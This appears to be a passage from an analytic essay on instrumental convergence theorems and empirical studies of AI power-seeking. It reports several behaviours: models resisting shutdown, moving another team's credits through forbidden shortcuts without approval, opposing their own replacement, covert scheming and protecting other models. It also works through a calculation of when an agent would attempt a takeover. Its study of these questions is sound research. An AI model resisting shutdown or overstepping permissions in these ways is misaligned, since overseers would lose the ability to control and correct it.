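Gallow gives Sia, the imaginary superintelligent agent, random desires and asks what it will choose. Each possible history of the world, including what Sia does in it, has a number for how well it satisfies those desires. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it.

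If Sia faces a single decision between two options, it is equally likely to choose either, even if the options are gathering resources and doing nothing. If there are n options, Sia chooses any particular one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so the minimum is 1/4 for three options and 1/8 for four. But the options needn't be equally likely, and Gallow finds three biases.

Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option leads to a known outcome, and each of two others leads to one of two further outcomes, decided by a coin toss. If the desires follow a normal distribution, Sia picks the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32% of the time. A coin toss's expected value is the average of two values, so it is less often extreme and therefore less likely to be the best or the worst of the three.

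Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and choose freely between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets the better of two histories, and if it changes them, it gets a third history. When the values of all three histories come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two-thirds of the time.

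Finally, Sia tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. Suppose it sees a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. It takes the first prize only if that is the best of the ten, so it waits nine times in ten.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. The bias towards later choices can favour risking death. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

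The connection with human extinction is just as uncertain. Eliminating people might remove a threat to Sia's future choices, but other agents also create choices, and attacking them would have unpredictable results. Even if a bias favours such a plan, the plan may still be very unlikely. Similarly, someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

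### Plans that begin with the same step

A reader of an early draft objected that even odds between any two plans don't imply even odds between first steps. The reader imagined a world that Sia could edit a million times, either making small edits throughout or improving its technology first and then making larger ones. Even if Sia were equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, nearly all the best plans could begin by improving technology.

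The reader is right that both can be true, as the corridor shows. If rewards are independent and uniform, a patient robot is equally likely to prefer the bay or the desk. But it goes right for three quarters of goals, because going right also leads to the window and the bench.

Gallow answered that two biases would work against each other in the reader's example. If improving technology gives Sia more choices later, more of the possible plans start with it, so Sia is more likely to choose it as a first step. But those plans may also leave more to chance, which makes each of them less likely to be the best. Gallow didn't know which effect would be stronger.

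The reader then proposed removing both effects by making the world fully predictable and giving Sia the same number of actions whether or not it had improved its technology. The reader still expected Sia to favor improving its technology, because doing so gives it more control over the final state of the world.

That depends on what Sia's desires are about. Suppose there are four ways to continue after improving technology and four ways to continue without it. If Sia can value all eight histories differently, as Gallow allows, each first step is best half the time. But suppose Sia cares only about the final state, and the four continuations lead to four different states with the technology but only two others without it. If the six states' values are independent draws from the same distribution, improving technology is best two-thirds of the time. In the earlier robot example, staying on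 likewise lost its advantage when goals could assign different values to different useless commands.

I think most people who worry about resources have goals about outcomes in mind, so the reader's version is closer to their concern.

Gallow's caution still applies to any real decision, where someone has to show that the step in question leads to more of the outcomes the agent might want.

### Whether one agent's power costs another

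Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, which Turner supervised, extends formal power from one agent to several. Each player in a game privately receives a goal, and all the players then act at once. A player's power is the best expected reward the player could get for each goal, averaged over the goals, with everyone else's strategy held fixed.

The result depends heavily on the other players. Someone working on a team project has the most power if their teammates carry out every request, and the least if their teammates sabotage everything. Usually, teammates have their own aims, which partly overlap with that person's.

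Stavrianos proves that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' powers add up to at least that total. A player's power is the best reward they could expect against the others' strategies, so it can't be less than the reward they do expect, and those expected rewards add up to the total. The powers add up to exactly the total only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

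Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The first gets 1 point if the sides match, and the second gets 1 point if they differ.

| How they play | First player's power | Second player's power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The first shows heads, the second chooses at random | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Both choose at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first row, the second player always loses but could always win by showing tails. If the second player chooses at random instead, their results improve but their power stays the same. The first player's power falls, because they can no longer rely on seeing heads. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as players get better at taking their opportunities. At equilibrium, one player can have more power only if the others have less.

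But the theorem assumes complete opposition, so it can't show that people and artificial agents will be opponents. Stavrianos suspects that at the other extreme, where all players have the same rewards, everyone can have maximum power at the same time.

A follow-up to the maze experiments at Gladstone AI examined a case between these extremes. The experimenters placed a "human" and an "AI" on a three-by-three grid, which gives 81 combinations of positions. The human first learned the best policy for each of its goals while the AI moved at random. The experimenters then froze the human's policy and let the AI learn its own best response. They measured the human's power as the average value its frozen policy achieved alongside the trained AI.

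When the human and the AI always had the same goal, they had the same power in every position. The human had slightly more power with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI could make better use of its freedom. When their goals were independent, the human tended to have less power where the AI had more options. The correlation between their powers across the 81 positions was about −0.5. It rose to zero only when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2, although that figure depends on how the experimenters mixed shared and independent goals.

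The agents conflicted even though they couldn't block each other and could occupy the same cell. Their goals caused the conflict by assigning a separate reward to each combination of positions, so each agent's reward depended on where the other stood. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, neither could have helped or hindered the other, and the correlation would have been zero. Freezing the human's policy also put the human at a disadvantage, because a real person could respond to what the AI did.

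Power need not be scarce, and one agent can lose it without another gaining any. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that each has absolute power over the toppings. If one of them stopped deferring and insisted on anchovies, the others would lose their power over the order, but that friend would gain none, having had complete control already. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power would require taking it from others.

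### What a forecast of disempowerment needs

Turner and colleagues say they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible, and they leave it to future work to extend their theory to trained systems. But they conjecture that farsighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad considers two ways to support this conjecture.

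One argument is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and needs to stop people from using those resources to close off its options. But disempowering people might also remove options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Anyone making this argument would have to show that, in the agent's actual situation, taking control opens more options than it closes. Even then, the agent might not value its options enough to cause a catastrophe.

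The theorems are about power, but to predict harm, we also need to know what an agent would use its power for. Formal power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, so an agent could want more of it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

We also need to know how badly the system's goals differ from ours. An agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but not dangerously so. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that might be dangerous. The agent might care far too little about some ways of disempowering people, or it might care so much about something else that, by its own values, the achievable gains would outweigh the harm.

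Finally, a forecast has to compare an attempt to take control with the agent's alternatives. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser would get a utility of s if the attempt succeeded, f if it failed, and c if it cooperated with people instead. It makes the attempt only if the chance of success is greater than

(c − f)/(s − f)

If success is worth 1, failure 0 and cooperation 0.9, the chance of success must be above 90% for the risk to be worth taking. If cooperation is worth only 0.2, a chance just over 20% is enough. Tarsney thinks the most interesting calculation would be how often agents would take such risks when success was unlikely and failure would be bad for them, but says that this requires a well-motivated distribution of goals and realistic assumptions about the risks. An agent whose task people are glad to help with may get a high value from cooperation, while one whose goal people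 would try to block gets a low value. We couldn't learn which of these agents we had built by counting the permutations of its goal.

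## Measuring ability and goal pursuit separately in trained models

To learn which kind of agent we have built, we need to see what it does under different goals. Suppose a language model controls the robot at the fork in the corridor. An experimenter assigns 1, 2, 3 and 4 points to the bay, the desk, the window and the bench, using each of the 24 possible orders, and asks the model to settle wherever it gets the most points. For each order, the experimenter first tests the model's ability by asking it to name the best place to settle, and then lets it drive the robot to see where it goes. In other runs, the model controls the robot but gets no points and no task.

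| Model | Names the best place | Goes right, with points | Goes right, without points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the points | 24 of 24 | 18 of 24 | Depends on its default |
| Able, but always accepts shutdown | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 | Never |
| Able, but always heads for the desk | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | Always |
| Picks a place at random | About 6 of 24 | About 18 of 24 | About 3 times in 4 |

A test of ability alone would give three of these models the same score. Counting right turns alone would not distinguish a model that pursues the points from one that picks at random. Only the runs without points show what a model does when nobody has given it a goal.

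A test like this would show whether a trained model meets the theorems' assumptions, though no experiment could refute the theorems themselves, since they are mathematics. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described here each carry out part of the test.

Researchers often run one model many times, but this doesn't sample many goals. If a model reliably pursues its points, 1,000 runs with the same points produce the same turn 1,000 times. We would learn precisely what the model does with that goal, but almost nothing about how many other goals favour the bay. Suppose a share p of goals favours going right, and runs with the same goal always agree. If we draw k goals at random, the standard error of our estimate of p is √(p(1−p)/k), however many times we repeat each goal. With p at 3/4, that is 0.43 for one goal, 0.14 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred. The same problem affects any aims the model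 acquired in training. All 1,000 runs use one trained model, so they are a single draw from the goals that training might have produced.

### Ability that a model doesn't use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, come closest to separating ability from pursuit. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

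(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement contains some error. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then uses the model's errors on that test to calculate how tall a tower the model could have built.

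With five blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the tallest two average 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but builds towers of 16 cm, it scores 1/2. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by making full use of the skill it has.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times at each of three sizes. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to using their full abilities, but most did not. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

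This measures how well models pursue a goal they are given. It is relevant to the power of an imperfect agent, which we calculated by assuming that the goal-to-policy function returns roughly the best policy the agent knows. These models often used a worse policy, so their results on a task would understate their ability. The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones, and that they know how to combine the steps. The run records support the second assumption, since the models nearly always had the right general approach.

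A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and either aim would conflict with measuring a block ten times. Their test covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't distinguish a model that isn't pursuing any goal from one that is pursuing a different goal.

### Estimating empowerment

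Empowerment can be calculated without choosing any goals, so it is an attractive measure of broad ability. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates it from records of what language models read and did. The original definition uses whichever mix of actions would give the agent the most influence, but the paper's version, effective empowerment, uses the mix the model actually chose. Effective empowerment is the number of bits that the model's action reveals about a later state, given the present one, averaged over the states the model visits.

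Effective empowerment shows how much difference a robot's actions make, but not whether it chooses them for a goal. A robot at the doorway that always goes to the desk has an effective empowerment of 0 there, because its action is fully predictable. If its users send it to the desk, the window and the bench equally often, and it stays where they send it, the figure approaches 1.58 bits as γ approaches 1. A robot that picks one of the three places at random and stays there gets the same score.

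Song and colleagues first checked their method on small grids and a disk-moving puzzle, where they could calculate the answer directly. They then applied it to four models doing tasks on copies of real websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher effective empowerment tended to get higher rewards, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. They found no such relation on the shopping site, perhaps because those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page. When they pooled the website results, the correlation was only 0.39.

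In the exceptions, models affected what happened next without achieving much. Qwen2.5-32B did badly on tasks set on a copy of Reddit but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40% of its runs it left the copy for external websites such as the real Reddit. In a simulated shop's customer service, every model failed at least 93% of tasks, but smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented many different invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message.

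Song and colleagues also required models to log in before starting some of the website tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, and estimated empowerment was higher when it typed valid login details than when it typed invalid ones. Logging in gives a model slightly more power because it opens up more of the site. But the tasks required it, so these runs are evidence about how models pursue a goal they were given. The empowerment measure doesn't refer to goals, but it was only applied to models that had one.

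### Useful keys and useless ones

A more direct test is to change whether a means is useful and see whether the model still takes it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, testing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in grids much like the mazes in which Harris calculated formal power. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time.

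The first 3,000 runs used 300 grids that varied in size and number of walls. The model made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the starting square with the goal, didn't significantly change its performance. This suggests that the model could pursue a goal in different positions, as retargetability would require, although every goal was of the same kind.

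In another grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and a key opened it. The model picked up the key in all 100 runs. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model did so in 17% of runs. This is good evidence that it usually took the key because the key helped. But in the grid without a door, 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short paths, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs. Keys are useful in most games and stories, so the model may have learned to associate them with success. Someone who saw only the runs with useless keys might conclude that it was gathering resources.

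Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's next few moves. This supports the idea that the model was planning a route, though it doesn't prove that the model used this information. Every run gave the model a goal, so all of these results concern the pursuit of a supplied goal.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, applied a similar idea to office work on a computer. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving cloud-computing credits from another team's budget without approval. Some shortcuts involve gaining resources or avoiding a scheduled shutdown. They ran each of ten models three times on every task under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

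These are the most informative conditions, with 210 runs each:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, and success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The comparison between the two conditions that permitted the shortcut is the best evidence here that models choose a means because it serves their task. Models took the shortcut at a rate of 8.1% when it helped and 0.5% when it didn't. They also took the forbidden shortcut much more often when it was the only way to finish. Telling models that success was critical made no difference.

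Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues scored task completion separately from use of the shortcut. When the official procedure worked, models completed 98.9% of the tasks, so the low rate of shortcuts wasn't due to a general lack of ability. When the procedure was blocked, they completed only 12%. In one blocked task, both GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 had access to the transfer tool, but GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and stopped, while GLM-5.1 moved the credits.

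These results support the step from a means being useful to a model pursuing it, but they also show that other considerations often outweigh usefulness. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the shortcuts, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. The results are weaker evidence about most goals, because seven tasks are a small sample and each task came with its own files, tools and rules, so the goal and the situation changed together. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also say that evidence about usefulness for a task doesn't establish convergence across final goals.

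### Shutdown and unclear instructions

A model may avoid shutdown because its instructions conflict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%.

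The experiments in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* used a similar set-up to find the cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through each of these conditions 1,000 times:

| What the model learned | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and should comply | 84% |
| Shutdown took priority over all other instructions | 100% |
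| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Nothing until it had finished its task | 100% |

The researchers counted any other next step as non-compliance, including attempts to submit answers early or save results, so Gemini didn't necessarily interfere with shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Its written reasoning suggests that it was trying to finish the maths problems, and sometimes includes speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. On that interpretation, getting round the shutdown might have seemed to be what the user wanted.

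In the last condition, Gemini had nothing left to do when the request arrived. This is close to a test without a goal, and it produced no sign that Gemini pursued continued operation for its own sake. The result also fits the earlier point that a task gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown only until the task is done.

A commenter objected that unclear instructions and instrumental convergence are compatible explanations for Gemini avoiding shutdown. The commenter argued that Gemini had a reason to avoid shutdown because it would have stopped the model from finishing its task, as expected under instrumental convergence, and that clear instructions outweighed this reason. One of the researchers replied that the experiment supports only a narrow form of convergence, in which being told to do a task gives the model a reason to avoid being turned off before it finishes. The researcher said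 this adds no evidence that training has produced a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter expected the narrow form to become general as systems think harder and notice that the same means serve many tasks.

Both sides can accept that Gemini was pursuing a goal its user had supplied. They disagree about what happens with other goals and more capable models, and the experiment can't settle this because the assigned task was always to solve maths problems. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the models' choices, so the results provide little evidence about whether the models would resist shutdown to continue causing a catastrophe.

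### Separate evidence about self-preservation

Other studies test for self-preservation but not whether it follows from a range of goals. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged each scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. They measured how often a model opposed the switch in the first role but supported it in the second. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

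The prompt gave the models roles with their own interests, which could explain why they appeared to pursue self-preservation without being told to. An actor can argue for the throne when playing a king and against it when playing a rebel, without wanting to rule. The models weren't really either system, and their recommendations had no effect on whether they kept running.

Migliarini and colleagues partly address this by having models judge the same scenarios from an outsider's position. Models playing the replacement mostly agreed with the outsider verdicts, but the models with the highest rates often disagreed with them when playing the system in use. So these models weren't arguing equally hard for whichever side they were on. This doesn't rule out role-play, since a model's training data may contain many more stories about machines that resist replacement than about machines that apply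 for a job.

A low rate is also ambiguous. In a version with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every challenger, including some with lower scores. It may have been consistent because it deferred to challengers rather than because it weighed the evidence.

A prompt can also supply the behaviour a study is looking for. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found covert misbehaviour in 22% to 32% of runs when models had only a harmless short-term task, and in roughly 74% to 81% when they also had a long-term goal. The long-term goals were things like self-preservation and gaining influence. The theorems predict that agents will seek these as means to other goals, so assigning them as goals can't test the prediction.

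The lower figures are weak evidence of goals that nobody supplied. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already misbehaved, so the rates don't show how common such behaviour is in general. The automated judge also over-reported misbehaviour. Compared with human labels, it missed no cases, but its accuracy and its precision (the share of flagged runs that were correctly flagged) were both 83.03%. Those figures are possible together only if it flagged every run in the sample. Some of the misbehaviour it reported in runs without a long-term goal may therefore be false positives.

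Models may also act to preserve other models, as they did in University of California research reported by Fortune (2026). The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from human writing to avoid harming others. If that is right, a model could interfere with a shutdown without pursuing its own survival as a means to another goal. Such behaviour could be dangerous, but its cause would differ from the one in the theorems.

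### Following one model through training

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it is a natural place to look for early instrumental behaviour. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether such training makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They gave 76 prompts written by He and colleagues to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies from different stages of its training. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving people.

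The rate was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers, and 38.2% after it had also learned from comparisons between answers. The model then began reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. The rate peaked at 46.1% after 200 steps but fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% before these later stages to 22.4% at the end.

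This is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to seek power. The exact rates are less certain, because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The model also only wrote about what it would do, and some prompts invited the behaviour, including one that asked for any steps "that humans may not immediately notice".

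Alparslan and colleagues note that a lower rate might mean the model had lost a tendency or had only become less likely to express it. Their results are therefore separate evidence about power-seeking and don't show whether the model had a goal of its own.

They also don't test whether the training process is retargetable, since the 16 versions are stages of a single training run with one set of rewards. That test would take many runs with different rewards, though a small model in a grid with a single one-way exit would be enough for a first attempt.
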